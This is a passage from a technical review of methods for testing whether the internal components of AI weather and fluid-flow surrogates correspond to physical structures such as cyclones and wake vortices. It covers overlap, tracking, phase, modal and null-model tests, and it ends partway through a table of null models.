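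They tested both rules on rainfall forecasts for East Africa, with the event defined as the wettest 10% of cells. One forecast passed the usual threshold of 0.55 when the window was about 2,000 km wide, even though the forecast and observed fractions were clearly negatively correlated at that scale. Over such a wide window, both maps were so flat that they resembled each other. The forecast beat the random forecast only in windows narrower than about 200 km.

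Covering too much area can also raise the score. For example, Antonio's formulas imply that doubling the component's average coverage raises the score from 0.50 to 0.57 if the two maps are uncorrelated and their fractions vary as much as the reference's average. Antonio recommends percentile thresholds, which make both regions cover the same area. This would also set the threshold for an anchor's map, which is otherwise arbitrary, but one could no longer tell from the score that the anchor's patch was too large.

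For the cylinder wake, the spacing of the vortices limits how wide the window can be. The incoming flow travels about six diameters per shedding cycle and the vortices move somewhat more slowly, so neighbouring vortices of opposite rotation are a little under three diameters apart. A wider window could count an anchor as a match when it is near the wrong vortex.

Wernli, Paulat and colleagues (2008), in *SAL*, proposed three numbers, for structure, amplitude and location. Structure, $S$, is positive if the forecast's rain areas are too large or too flat and negative if they are too small or too peaked. Amplitude, $A$, is the relative difference in average rainfall. Both range from −2 to 2, according to a presentation from FMI, the Finnish Meteorological Institute. Location, $L$, ranges from 0 to 2 and combines the distance between the two maps' centres of mass with the difference in how far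 the individual rain areas lie from those centres. The second part is needed because one blob halfway between two vortices would have the same centre of mass as the pair.

A forecast is perfect if its structure, amplitude and location scores are all zero. Paulat, Frei and colleagues show in slides on the method why one overlap score is not enough. A forecast with the right shape in the wrong place has no hits, while a shapeless one that happens to overlap the observed rain has some, though most people would prefer the first. For attention weights, amplitude has little meaning because weights and vorticity have different units, but structure and location would still apply.

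Object matching pairs individual structures. *Forecast verification* describes one such method, MODE, which smooths each map, applies a threshold to find separate objects, and matches objects across the two maps by position, size and shape. Unmatched objects count as misses or false alarms. Another method, CRA, splits the total error for each object into parts due to location, volume and pattern. Either method could show that an anchor detects most vortices but consistently places them too far downstream, which would not be visible in a single F1 score.

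The simplest location measure is the distance from a component's peak to the centre of the event. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) used it to compare two kinds of sparse autoencoder on the weather model SONNY. During the European heatwave of June 2019, a feature from the new, nonlinear kind peaked 2° from the centre, while the best match from the standard kind peaked 51° away, over the Middle East. For Typhoon Mangkhut, both peaked within 3° of the centre.

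The heatwave result depends heavily on what "best match" means. The standard autoencoder had 566 working features. If their peaks were scattered at random over the globe, about four would lie within 10° of any point. So the 51° gap shows that the feature Cheon selected peaked far from the heatwave, but it doesn't show that the standard autoencoder had no feature near it.

### Measuring cyclone features in GraphCast

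*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough example of such measurement. It examined GraphCast during 205 cyclones in 2018 and 2019, at 2,115 times six hours apart. GraphCast represents the atmosphere at 40,962 points and processes it in 16 layers. Liu, Li and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on each layer, each with different random starting values, for a total of 80. Each autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which 32 could be active at each point.

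Their reference came from an international archive of storm tracks. It gives each cyclone's centre and the distance to which winds of at least 34 knots extend. They compared every feature with the storms in three ways:

- **Position** is the F1 score between the points where the feature is active and the area of strong winds.
- **Intensity deviation**, $D$, is the feature's peak activation inside the storm minus the depth of the storm's low pressure. Both are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the whole period.
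- **Pressure structure** is the rank correlation between the feature's activation and the drop in pressure, point by point around the storm.

They summarised each by its median over time. In the main autoencoder for layer 8, the feature with the best position score had a median F1 of 0.512, an intensity deviation of 0.180 and a pressure correlation of 0.644. The feature's F1 rose to 0.846 on 1 September 2019, when Hurricane Dorian peaked. The match was much poorer while Dorian was forming and weakening, which a single picture of the mature storm would not have shown.

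Liu and colleagues do not report a chance level for F1, but the area formula gives a rough estimate. If strong winds extend 200 km from the centre, two simultaneous storms cover about 0.05% of the globe, and a random region of any size would average an F1 of at most 0.001, so chance placement cannot explain an F1 of 0.512. A tougher comparison would be a simple threshold on low pressure or strong rotation, which might detect cyclones just as well.

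The pressure correlation is easier to achieve because pressure is lowest near the centre of a cyclone and rises outwards, so any feature that peaks at the centre and fades with distance will correlate with it. Position and pressure scores will often be high together, even if the feature carries no information about pressure beyond the storm's location. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes of a cyclone vary together and that their analysis can't separate this covariation from how GraphCast encodes them.

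The intensity measure is weaker still. The study's only baseline is a feature that is never active, which would have a median absolute deviation of 0.252. The leading feature has a median deviation of 0.180, so its median absolute deviation is at least 0.180, which is at most 29% better than the baseline. A small deviation also doesn't show that a feature follows a storm's strengthening and weakening, because its activation might stay near a typical value throughout. Correlating activation with storm intensity over time would directly test whether the feature follows these changes.

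### How many features share a cyclone?

Liu and colleagues then measured how widely each relation was spread over the autoencoder's features by applying the effective-number formula to the features' scores. The result was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity, out of 3,589 features with usable scores. To find features that matched both position and pressure, they scaled each set of scores to sum to one and took the smaller value for each feature. The effective number of this overlap was 4.4. They conclude that information about cyclones is spread over several features, with position and pressure structure concentrated in a smaller shared group.

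Most of the features that contribute to the 18.5 overlap cyclones only weakly, so it is not a count of cyclone detectors. The four best position scores were 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154, which alone have an effective number of 3.1. For the whole set to reach 18.5, these four can make up at most 41% of the total score. The rest comes from features that score below 0.154, most of them below 0.1. As with the 90 faint cells, the effective number should be reported with the individual values. The 703 for intensity probably includes many features that score better than a silent one without following intensity at all.

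Two of the four leading features had positive pressure correlations, 0.644 and 0.442. The other two had negative ones, so they were active around cyclones but less so where the pressure was lowest. Liu and colleagues chose to study four features after looking at this autoencoder, then kept that number for the other 79, which prevented them from picking a convenient number each time.

Across the five seeds at layer 8, the best feature's F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second-best ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. The main autoencoder is at the top of both ranges, so its single dominant cyclone feature is not typical. Within each group of four, the effective number for position was between 3.1 and 3.9. These values are weaker evidence of sharing than they seem, because the maximum is 4 and the value is 3.1 even for the main autoencoder, where the best feature's F1 is two and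 a half times the second-best's. The smallest lead, 0.027, is better evidence, because two features in that autoencoder match cyclones almost equally well.

The effective number for pressure structure varied more, from 1.2 to 2.9, and in one autoencoder the feature with the best position score did not have the best pressure correlation. The pattern was steadier across layers. With the main seed, the feature with the best position score had a positive pressure correlation at all 16 layers, between 0.379 and 0.741. It ranked first or second of the four features by pressure correlation at 13 layers, compared with an average of eight expected from random ranking.

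Finally, the researchers tested whether features matched the current storm or the future one. GraphCast takes the weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. For each autoencoder, they took the feature that best matched the storm's current position and scored the same activation against the storm now and six hours later. Up to layer 7, the feature matched the current position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onwards, it matched the later position better, and from layer 9 it also matched the later pressure structure better. The intensity deviation hardly changed.

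This comparison needs no separate chance level because it scores the same activation against two references of nearly the same size and shape. The references are also different enough to tell apart. A storm moving at 18 km/h travels 108 km in six hours, so a disc with a radius of 200 km would have an F1 of 0.66 with its later position. The researchers chose each feature for its match with the present storm, which favored the present reference, but in the deeper layers the features still matched the future storm better.

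## How can a claim about following a structure through time be measured?

"Tracking" a vortex can mean two things. A component could be a follower, which moves downstream with one vortex, or a fixed window, which stays in one place and responds each time a vortex passes.

Kumar and colleagues describe their anchors in language that fits both fixed windows and followers. They associate one anchor with shedding in the near wake. No vortex stays there for long, so if that anchor never leaves, it must be a fixed window. But they also conclude that some anchors "track transient features", which sounds like a description of followers. An engineer could use a follower to see where a particular vortex is, or a fixed window to see when the next one arrives.

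A simple model of the wake shows why frequency can't settle the matter. Suppose vorticity along a line downstream of the cylinder varies as

$$\omega(x,t)=A\cos\!\big[2\pi(x/\lambda-ft)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the distance between successive vortices with the same rotation and $f$ is the shedding frequency. The pattern moves at speed $\lambda f$. At any fixed $x$, the vorticity oscillates at frequency $f$, so a fixed window does too. A follower moves at the same speed as the pattern and always sees the same vorticity. It would show the frequency $f$ only if it returned to the cylinder once per cycle to pick up a new vortex. A spectral peak at $f$ is therefore compatible with both.

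The path of the component's centre does separate them. If $a_i(t)$ is the component's weight in cell $i$, which has area $A_i$ and position $x_i$, the centre is

$$c(t)=\frac{\sum_i a_i(t)\,A_i\,x_i}{\sum_i a_i(t)\,A_i}.$$

Over one shedding cycle, a follower's centre moves a distance $\lambda$ downstream, while a fixed window's centre returns to where it started. The measurement should cover whole cycles, because a fixed window's centre can move back and forth as vortices pass through it. Researchers should also subtract any faint background. If 30% of an anchor's weight is spread evenly over the channel and the rest is in a moving patch, the centre moves at 70% of the patch's speed.

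Courant's frames are 10 seconds apart and the cycle lasts 45 seconds, so a vortex moves about 22% of $\lambda$ per frame. Vortices of opposite rotation alternate, so this is 44% of the distance to the next vortex of either kind. If a program linked each vortex to the nearest one in the next frame, the correct match would be 44% of that distance forwards and the closest wrong match 56% backwards, so a small error could make the wake appear to flow upstream. Requiring the rotation to match makes the two much easier to tell apart, because the correct match is then 22% of $\lambda$ forwards and the closest wrong one 78% backwards.

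Kumar and colleagues note that the Gaussian window they tried on the steady flows could in principle let an anchor follow a moving feature, because the network can shift the window's centre. They did not try it on the cylinder flow.

### Courant's frequency evidence

Kumar and colleagues computed power spectra from a 40-step run that lasted 400 seconds, four times as long as the training sequences. They reduced each anchor's latent vector to a few principal components, and the spectra of the two leading components peaked at the shedding frequency, about 0.022 Hz. For one representative anchor, they also used a wavelet transform to estimate the strongest frequency around each moment. That frequency stayed within 20% of the shedding frequency for roughly 300 seconds, then drifted lower.

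The settings in their appendix can be used to calculate how demanding these comparisons are, although their paper doesn't do so. One sample every 10 seconds gives 4.5 samples per cycle, enough to detect the oscillation but not its detailed shape. For the velocity spectra, they split each series into overlapping segments up to half its length. If they did the same for the anchors, each segment lasted 200 seconds and the spectrum has values only every 0.005 Hz. The closest frequencies to the shedding frequency are then 0.020 and 0.025 Hz, so a match means agreement to within about 10%. A peak placed at random among the ten positive frequencies would land on one of those two 20% of the time.

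For the wavelet result, their formula gives a search range of 0.0028 to 0.045 Hz. If a random peak is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, its chance of being within 20% of the shedding frequency is

$$\frac{\ln(1.2/0.8)}{\ln(0.045/0.0028)}\approx 0.15 .$$

Remaining in the band for 300 seconds by chance is much less likely. Each wavelet estimate uses roughly a minute of data on either side, so 300 seconds contain two or three nearly independent readings. The probability of three in a row falling in the band would be about 0.3%, so the anchor very probably oscillates at close to the shedding frequency.

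However, any surrogate that predicts the oscillation from a latent state must encode its timing somewhere in that state. Courant's decoder has no memory and computes the velocity at a point only from that point and the current latent vectors, so the predicted wake would freeze if those vectors stopped changing. The vectors could in principle oscillate at half the wake's frequency, since squaring an oscillation doubles its frequency. A network with components that nobody could interpret would pass the same test if its forecasts were accurate. Keeping the right frequency for some 200 seconds beyond the training horizon is a good forecasting result, but it is little evidence of what each anchor does.

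The spectra also describe the contents of the latent vectors, whereas the claims about tracking are based on maps of attention weights. An anchor's contents could oscillate while its map stays the same. Since all 64 anchors exchange information at every step, even the contents of the anchor labelled as the boundary layer might oscillate at the shedding frequency.

Cylinders of different sizes would provide a better test. Their radii in the dataset range from 0.75 to 4 metres, so they should shed vortices at different frequencies. A researcher could plot each anchor's peak frequency against that of the predicted velocity nearby. If an anchor has a local role, the two frequencies should match in every simulation.

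Kumar and colleagues also draw evidence from the Jacobian of the processor, the matrix that describes how a small change in the latent vectors alters their rate of change. Complex eigenvalues of this matrix indicate oscillation. Early in the run, they find a pair with a modulus near 1 and imaginary parts of about ±0.65. They convert an eigenvalue $\lambda$ to an angular frequency with $\omega=\arg(\lambda)/\Delta\tau$, where $\Delta\tau$ is the time step, and report that the result matches the shedding frequency.

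The numbers do not support that match. If the real part is positive, the angle is 0.71 radians per step, or 0.113 cycles per step. With 10-second steps, the frequency is 0.011 Hz, half the shedding frequency. A cycle of 4.5 steps would require an angle of 1.40 radians per step, and therefore an imaginary part of 0.98.

The formula also assumes a matrix that maps one state to the next, but this Jacobian gives a rate of change. Courant advances its state by adding a step size $h$ times that rate, which multiplies a small disturbance by $1+h\lambda$. If $h=1$ and the real part is −0.76, the frequency is 0.019 Hz, which is fairly close to the right one, but the disturbance shrinks by 31% at every step. If the real part is +0.76, the frequency is 0.006 Hz and the disturbance grows. The eigenvalues therefore add little to the evidence from the spectra that the frequency is right. They move towards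 the real axis late in the run, which is consistent with the oscillation dying out.

Kumar and colleagues suggest monitoring long runs by their latent frequency. This doesn't depend on any anchor having a physical role, but it requires knowing the correct frequency in advance and evidence from more than one run. Researchers could use the 30 test simulations to check whether the frequency leaves the 20% band before the forecast error rises.

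### Autocorrelation

The most common measure of temporal coherence is lag-1 autocorrelation, which compares a component's activation at each time step with its activation at the next:

$$r_1=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(a_{t+1}-\bar a)}{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}.$$

It is close to 1 for a signal that changes slowly and close to 0 for one that jumps at random. Features like those in Walrus whose activity changed completely between steps would score low.

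The score depends heavily on the interval between frames. A sine wave with 4.5 samples per cycle has a lag-1 autocorrelation of $\cos 80^\circ\approx 0.17$, so a fixed window that responded perfectly to shedding would appear almost incoherent. With one frame per second, the same window would score 0.99. At the original 4.5 frames per cycle, a lag of nine frames spans exactly two cycles, and the window would score 1. Periodic flows therefore need autocorrelations at several lags, which takes more than the ten frames that Courant normally predicts.

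A component that carries no information can also score high. In *Unsupervised Learning of Spatiotemporally Coherent Metrics*, Goroshin, Bruna and colleagues (2014) note that constant features are perfectly slow but uninformative. They measured coherence by whether a frame's nearest neighbours in feature space came from the same scene, and warned that even colour histograms can do well on this test if the scenes look different enough. Likewise, a component that encoded only the cylinder's radius would be perfectly stable within each simulation and would distinguish one simulation from another, but it would not follow anything in the wake.

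In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) measured both coherence and information. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of DINOv2, an image model, as it processed short videos of people handling objects. To measure how much information the features retained, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify which of 174 actions each video showed.

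| Features | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's own activations | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| The same, smoothed afterwards | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| Autoencoder trained for coherence | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Best coherence in the study | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The standard autoencoder reduced coherence because it keeps only the 64 largest activations at each place and time. A small change between frames can alter which features are kept, so a feature may disappear and return while the object it responds to barely changes. Averaging each activation with earlier ones raised the autocorrelation only slightly, to 0.28, and cut probe accuracy by more than half. Training the autoencoder to produce similar activations in consecutive frames improved both autocorrelation and probe accuracy, but it reconstructed DINOv2's activations less well, explaining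 32% of their variance instead of 45%.

The tiny gain from smoothing is odd, because the same averaging should give pure noise an autocorrelation of about 0.7 in a long series, and two other smoothing methods in the study lowered the score. The experiment is better evidence that smoothing can destroy information than that it reliably raises the score. But the noise calculation shows that autocorrelation is easy to inflate, since smoothing could give a component with no content a score of 0.7. Researchers should report autocorrelation next to a measure of how much information about the flow the component retains, such as how well its activation predicts the position of the nearest vortex.

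Dokme and Vishwanath's training method also pairs the same position in consecutive frames, which they acknowledge works less well when the camera moves. In a wake, everything of interest moves, so a coherence score computed at fixed positions would rate parts that stay in a fixed window above parts that follow a structure.

### Scores from object tracking

Computer vision researchers have developed networks that separate a video into objects without labels. These networks have a fixed number of latent vectors, called slots, each of which should hold one object. Weis, Chitta and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences*, scored slots with metrics from multi-object tracking, the task of following many people or cars at once. On videos of simple moving shapes, they compared a network that treated every frame separately with an extended version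 that carried information between frames. The two would have looked about equally good in any single frame, since they missed 4.4% and 4.8% of object appearances. But the object had changed slots in 20.3% of appearances with the first network and 0.2% with the second.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, found the same gap in real videos, using the adjusted Rand index to compare slots with labelled objects. On single images, a frame-by-frame method scored 0.417 and a model with temporal links scored 0.419. Over whole videos, the frame-by-frame method scored 0.121 and the temporal model 0.321. They then removed the part of the temporal model that predicts how slots change and started each frame from the previous frame's slots. This version scored 0.330, so stable identities did not depend on a learned model of motion. Courant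 also computes each latent vector by adding a change to the previous one, which builds in some continuity whatever the anchor represents.

Tracking metrics differ in which mistakes they count. An identity switch occurs when a tracked object receives a different label from the one it had before. The metric IDF1 instead pairs whole tracks, allowing each predicted track to match only one real object. As *MOTChallenge* (2020) gives it,

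$$\mathrm{IDF1}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{IDTP}}{2\,\mathrm{IDTP}+\mathrm{IDFP}+\mathrm{IDFN}},$$

where IDTP counts the detections on which paired tracks agree, IDFP the remaining predicted detections and IDFN the remaining real ones.

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, argue that IDF1 puts too much weight on keeping identities and that an older metric, MOTA, puts too much on detection. Their own metric, HOTA, is the geometric mean of a detection score and an association score. The detection score is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct, missed and false ones. For the association score, they take each correct detection and compare the predicted track it belongs to with the real one:

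$$\mathcal A=\frac{\mathrm{TPA}}{\mathrm{TPA}+\mathrm{FNA}+\mathrm{FPA}}.$$

TPA counts the detections the two tracks share, FNA counts those only in the real track, and FPA counts those only in the predicted track. The association score is the average of $\mathcal A$ over all correct detections.

Suppose a fixed window in the wake is one spacing, $\lambda$, long. Vortices move 22% of $\lambda$ per frame, so each one spends four or five frames inside. Over 36 frames, eight vortices with the same rotation pass through, four of them visible for five frames and four for four. If we count a correct detection whenever the vortex's centre is in the window, and ignore vortices outside it, the window detects every vortex in every frame. Treated as a single track, it scores as follows:

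| Measure | Score of the fixed window |
|---|---|
| Identity switches | 0 |
| MOTA | 1.00 |
| IDF1 | 0.14 |
| Association recall | 1.00 |
| Association precision | 0.13 |
| HOTA | 0.36 |

There are no identity switches because each vortex only ever has one label. All eight share it, but the standard definition counts only an object that changes label, as Luiten and colleagues point out. MOTA subtracts misses, false alarms and switches from a perfect score, so it is perfect too. IDF1 can credit the window with only one vortex, seen for five frames out of 36. For the association score, the average of $\mathcal A$ is

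$$\frac{4\times5^2+4\times4^2}{36^2}\approx 0.127,$$

and its square root is 0.36.

High association recall with low association precision is characteristic of a fixed window. If several components took turns following one vortex, recall would be low and precision high. The scores also depend on the length of the run, so only runs of equal length are comparable. Over nine frames with two vortices, for example, the same window would have an IDF1 of 0.56 and a HOTA of 0.71.

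Poor outlines can also lower IDF1. *TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared slot networks on crowded computer-generated videos. One network scored 82.1 out of 100 for grouping pixels by object but 14.9 for IDF1. Its average overlap with the real objects was 23.0, which would lower IDF1 even if every slot kept following the same object. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) reports HOTA and IDF1 for slots because segmentation scores reflect identity "only indirectly".

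Nguyen and colleagues trace many of the lost identities to objects that disappear. When an object is hidden, its slot is still used to represent something visible, so it drifts to another object. They added a learned switch that can freeze and silence a slot. On long videos with many hidden objects, IDF1 rose to 36.9, while no earlier method exceeded 4.3. Courant has no such switch, and softmax gives every anchor a positive weight everywhere. A follower might well drift to something else once its vortex had left the channel, so a fair test would score it only while the vortex is present.

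Scores for whole videos can also hide brief failures. *iSEE* (2026) notes that most frames show an object in plain view, so losing it during one occlusion hardly changes HOTA or IDF1. Its alternative metric checks whether the object is back in its original slot after each occlusion. The slot that holds an object is the one with the most attention on the object's visible pixels. Researchers could similarly find the anchor with the most weight inside each vortex as it forms. If the same near-wake anchor has the most weight in every new vortex, it is a consistent fixed window, even though it would score badly on HOTA.

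*Toward Open-World Video Segmentation over Long Horizons* (2026) has an area-based measure that could detect when a component spreads over several vortices at once. It adds up the overlap between a predicted track and each real object over the whole video, then checks whether one object dominates. A low value means that the track is spread across several objects.

### Carrying the map forward with the flow

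A vortex detector isn't needed to test whether a map moves with the fluid. Froyland, Santitissadeekorn and Monahan (2010), in *Transport in time-dependent dynamical systems*, looked for regions that stay together in a changing flow, such as the Antarctic polar vortex. They started with a region $A_t$ at one time and a region $A_{t+\tau}$ of equal mass at a later time, and measured

$$\rho=\frac{\mu\big(A_t\cap\Phi^{-1}(A_{t+\tau})\big)}{\mu(A_t)} .$$

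Here $\Phi$ moves each parcel of fluid from its first position to its later one, and $\mu$ measures mass. The ratio is the share of the fluid in the first region that ends up in the second. It was computed by dividing the domain into small boxes, placing 400 points in each and following the points through the flow.

For a surrogate, the two regions would be the places where a component is active at the two times. A component that perfectly follows a body of fluid scores 1. If the fluid moves at the same speed as the vortices, a fixed window of length $\lambda$ scores 0.78 after one frame, 0.33 after three and 0 after five. Comparing consecutive frames would therefore make a fixed window look much like a component that follows the fluid, so the interval should be long enough for the fluid to cross the component.

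Froyland and colleagues warn that a ratio of 1 can be trivial, because any region scores 1 if the later region is defined as wherever its fluid went. In a chaotic flow, that later region soon becomes a tangle of thin filaments, so they require the ratio to stay high when a little random diffusion is added. This is less of a problem for a component, because the model produces the component's later map. But a component could still follow an arbitrary blob of fluid between two vortices, so a claim about vortices also needs an overlap score.

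Vortices also form and leave during a run. *Detecting the birth and death of finite-time coherent sets* (2021) extends these methods to regions that appear and disappear within a longer period, which would help decide when to start and stop scoring how well a part of the model follows a vortex.

Attention weights vary smoothly, so drawing a boundary around them loses information. Researchers can instead carry the whole attention map forward with the fluid, then correlate both the carried map and the original with the component's actual map at the later time. If the carried map fits better, the component moves with the flow, and if the original fits better, the component is closer to a fixed window. Liu and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared cyclone features with a storm's current position and its position six hours later.

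### Phase

A fixed window that responds to shedding should also respond at the right moment in each cycle. Suppose $\theta(t)$ is the phase of the component's oscillation and $\varphi(t)$ is the phase of the sideways velocity at a point in the wake. The phase-locking value is

$$\mathrm{PLV}=\left|\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}e^{\,i(\theta(t)-\varphi(t))}\right| .$$

The phase-locking value is 1 if the component always leads or lags the structure by the same amount, and near 0 if the phase difference drifts through all possible values. This is a stricter test of frequency than a 20% band. Over 400 seconds, a component whose frequency was 10% too low would fall behind by almost a whole cycle and have a phase-locking value of only 0.12.

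But two steady oscillations with the same frequency are always locked, whatever causes them, so in a periodic wake a perfect phase-locking value is almost as easy to achieve as a matching spectral peak. The size of the lag is more informative. Vortices reach downstream windows later, so two windows a distance $\Delta x$ apart should differ in phase by $360^\circ\times\Delta x/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ a little under six cylinder diameters, windows 1.5 diameters apart should differ by slightly more than a quarter of a cycle, or about 12 seconds. If every anchor oscillated in unison, the phase-locking values would be perfect but the lags would be wrong.

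The start of each simulation offers another check. Kumar and colleagues raise the inlet speed from zero during the first second, and a regular vortex street takes time to develop after that. A component that responds to shedding should begin to oscillate when the wake does, and its oscillation should grow at the same rate. A component that oscillates for some other reason might start before the wake does.

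### Modes with a known frequency

Phase and frequency tests need a reference that covers the whole wake, and modal decomposition can provide one. Kumar and colleagues describe two classical methods. Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD) represents a flow as fixed spatial patterns, called modes, whose strengths vary over time. A POD mode can mix several frequencies, whereas dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) gives each mode a single frequency and growth rate.

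DMD looks for a matrix that turns each snapshot of the flow into the next as accurately as possible. The matrix's eigenvectors are the modes. An eigenvalue's angle gives the mode's frequency, and its size shows whether the mode grows or decays. With snapshots every 10 seconds, steady shedding at 0.0222 Hz should have the eigenvalues

$$e^{\pm i\,80^\circ}\approx 0.17\pm0.98i .$$

The corresponding mode has a strength and a phase at every point in the channel, so it predicts the timing of a fixed window anywhere in the wake without assuming that the vortices are evenly spaced.

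Spectral POD is better suited to noisy or turbulent flows. It splits a long recording into segments, computes the frequencies in each, and finds the patterns that account for the most energy at each frequency across all the segments. It needs much more data than one 400-second forecast, which yields only three 200-second segments that overlap by half. Courant's original simulations last 1,000 seconds and would yield nine.

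These methods always return modes, including some that do not correspond to anything in the flow. The theory of the Koopman operator gives a way to detect them. This operator acts on measurements of a system instead of on its state, and it is linear even when the system is not. If $g$ is a measurement and $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, the operator turns $g(x_t)$ into $g(x_{t+1})$. A true eigenfunction satisfies $g(x_{t+1})=\lambda g(x_t)$ at every step, so the error of a candidate is

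$$\mathrm{res}(\lambda,g)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t|g(x_{t+1})-\lambda g(x_t)|^2}{\sum_t|g(x_t)|^2}} .$$

*Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) tested such residuals on a cylinder wake at a Reynolds number of 100 in a channel, a setting much like Courant's. The true eigenvalues lie on the unit circle at multiples of the shedding frequency. The standard calculation also produced spurious eigenvalues, which the residuals revealed. *Sparsity-promoting algorithms for the discovery of informative Koopman invariant subspaces* (2020) checked how far each mode departed from linear evolution in wakes at three Reynolds numbers, then removed modes that added little to the reconstruction. It kept only 32 to 34 of 297 modes.

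Researchers could apply the same idea to a single component. A pure oscillation with frequency $f$, sampled every $\Delta t$ seconds, satisfies

$$a_{t+1}+a_{t-1}=2\cos(2\pi f\Delta t)\,a_t .$$

For Courant's wake, the factor on the right is 0.35. A researcher could subtract the component's mean activation, then compute the difference between the two sides relative to the typical size of $a_t$. This error is 0 if the component follows the shedding perfectly, about 0.27 if it oscillates 10% too slowly, and about 1.46 if it is pure noise. The error also rises if the component follows the shedding only occasionally, unlike the position of a spectral peak.

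The amount of data limits this approach. Courant's latent state contains 8,192 numbers, but a 40-step forecast supplies only about 40 examples. A matrix fitted to so few examples can usually reproduce every step exactly, so its residual would be zero even for spurious modes. *Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024) studied this situation in a cylinder wake and found that a corrected method could detect the spurious eigenvalues but the naive residual could not. Fitting a single component at a known frequency avoids the problem because only the mean is left to adjust.

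Modes are a better reference for fixed windows than for components that follow a structure. The shedding mode extends along the whole wake, so a small patch that moves with one vortex will overlap it poorly and can't be described by one frequency. Kumar and colleagues similarly note that linear decompositions work poorly on flows dominated by transport. For a component that is supposed to move, the path of its centre and the flow-carried map are more direct tests.

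## How good a match would chance or an untrained model produce?

Simple formulas, like the area formula for F1, give the average score expected by chance when cells and time steps are independent. But in a flow, neighbouring cells and successive frames are nearly alike, so unrelated signals match much better than the formulas predict. The study of Walrus shows how large this effect can be.

### Ranking Walrus's features by enstrophy

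Rosenfeld and Sonnewald chose a simple shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past one another in a two-dimensional box and the boundaries between them roll up into vortices. They trained their sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of Walrus's 40 blocks, then looked closely at three simulations. They picked simulation 50 as their reference because of how fast its enstrophy changed.

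The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy, compared with a threshold of 0.30 from shuffled data. That threshold is the 99th percentile of the shuffled correlations, so about 1% of unrelated features should exceed it. About 10% of features did according to the paper's text, or 6% according to a figure caption. Both figures are above 1%, so either many features are related to enstrophy or the threshold is too low.

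The equations for this flow suggest another problem. They contain no forcing, so viscosity makes enstrophy fall at every moment:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int \omega^2\,dA=-2\nu\int|\nabla\omega|^2\,dA .$$

A rank correlation uses only the order of the values. If enstrophy falls at every step, as the equation requires, ranking the steps by enstrophy reverses their order in time. The score of 0.85 would then mean only that the feature's total activation declined fairly steadily during the run. Kinetic energy also falls throughout such a flow, so it would give the same score.

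Rosenfeld and Sonnewald repeated the ranking with what appears to be enstrophy's rate of change, which doesn't have to rise or fall steadily. The best correlation was 0.50, barely above a threshold of 0.48. It is puzzling that this threshold is higher than the first ranking's, because the spread of rank correlations after shuffling depends only on the number of time steps, which should be the same in both rankings.

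They also plotted the features as maps. In simulation 50, some of the top features formed large patches that coincided with recognisable parts of the flow, such as the channels between layers. In simulation 3, which has the same Reynolds number, even the top features formed no coherent patterns. When they ranked the features over all simulations together, the maps of the top ten were very similar in simulations 50 and 56 at time step 15, although the Reynolds numbers differ by a factor of five. The similarity did not last into the later snapshots.

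The feature maps might look alike early on because the inputs do. If both runs began with similar layers of fluid, the flows had little time to diverge by step 15, and almost any function would still give similar outputs for both. Researchers could check this by measuring how similar the two flows are at each step, along with the feature maps.

### Why shuffling sets the threshold too low

Enstrophy and a feature's total activation both change gradually. Two such series often correlate by accident because each spends long stretches above or below its average. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) describes how standard tests can find these correlations significant even when the signals are unrelated. Shuffling one series makes it jump about at random, so its accidental matches with the other mostly cancel out. The shuffled correlations are then too weak a baseline, and a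 test that uses them gives too many false positives, as *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) explains.

The effective sample size estimates how many independent observations two such series are worth. *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* gives a common version:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=N\,\frac{1-r_1r_2}{1+r_1r_2},$$

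where $N$ is the number of time steps and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the lag-1 autocorrelations of the two series. If either is zero, all the observations count.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald don't report these autocorrelations, but an illustration shows what is at stake. With 100 time steps and autocorrelations of 0.95, the effective sample size is

$$100\times\frac{1-0.9025}{1+0.9025}\approx 5 .$$

With five independent observations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The best feature's correlation of 0.85 would not be significant, even before correcting for the search through 22,528 features. The paper's p-value of about $3\times10^{-31}$ was calculated as if every time step were independent.

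Milder autocorrelation could explain the large number of features above the threshold. If both autocorrelations were 0.82, the effective sample size would be about 20, and correlations between unrelated series would have a standard deviation of about 0.23. Roughly 10% of them would exceed 0.30, which matches the share given in the paper's text. That share could therefore have arisen without any feature following enstrophy.

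The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that the correlation between time steps fades at a constant rate as they get further apart, and that neither series has a trend, whereas enstrophy in a decaying flow does. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) found in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* that ignoring the same loss of information in brain scans gives the wrong margin of error for a correlation.

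### Null models that preserve more

A good null model keeps everything about the signals except the relationship under test. The table lists six null models, ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest because they test different claims.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | The values | Their order, and so all smoothness |
| Circular time shift | The order, except at one join | Alignment in time |
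| Phase randomisation | The strength of each frequency | Alignment in time and the shape of the signal |
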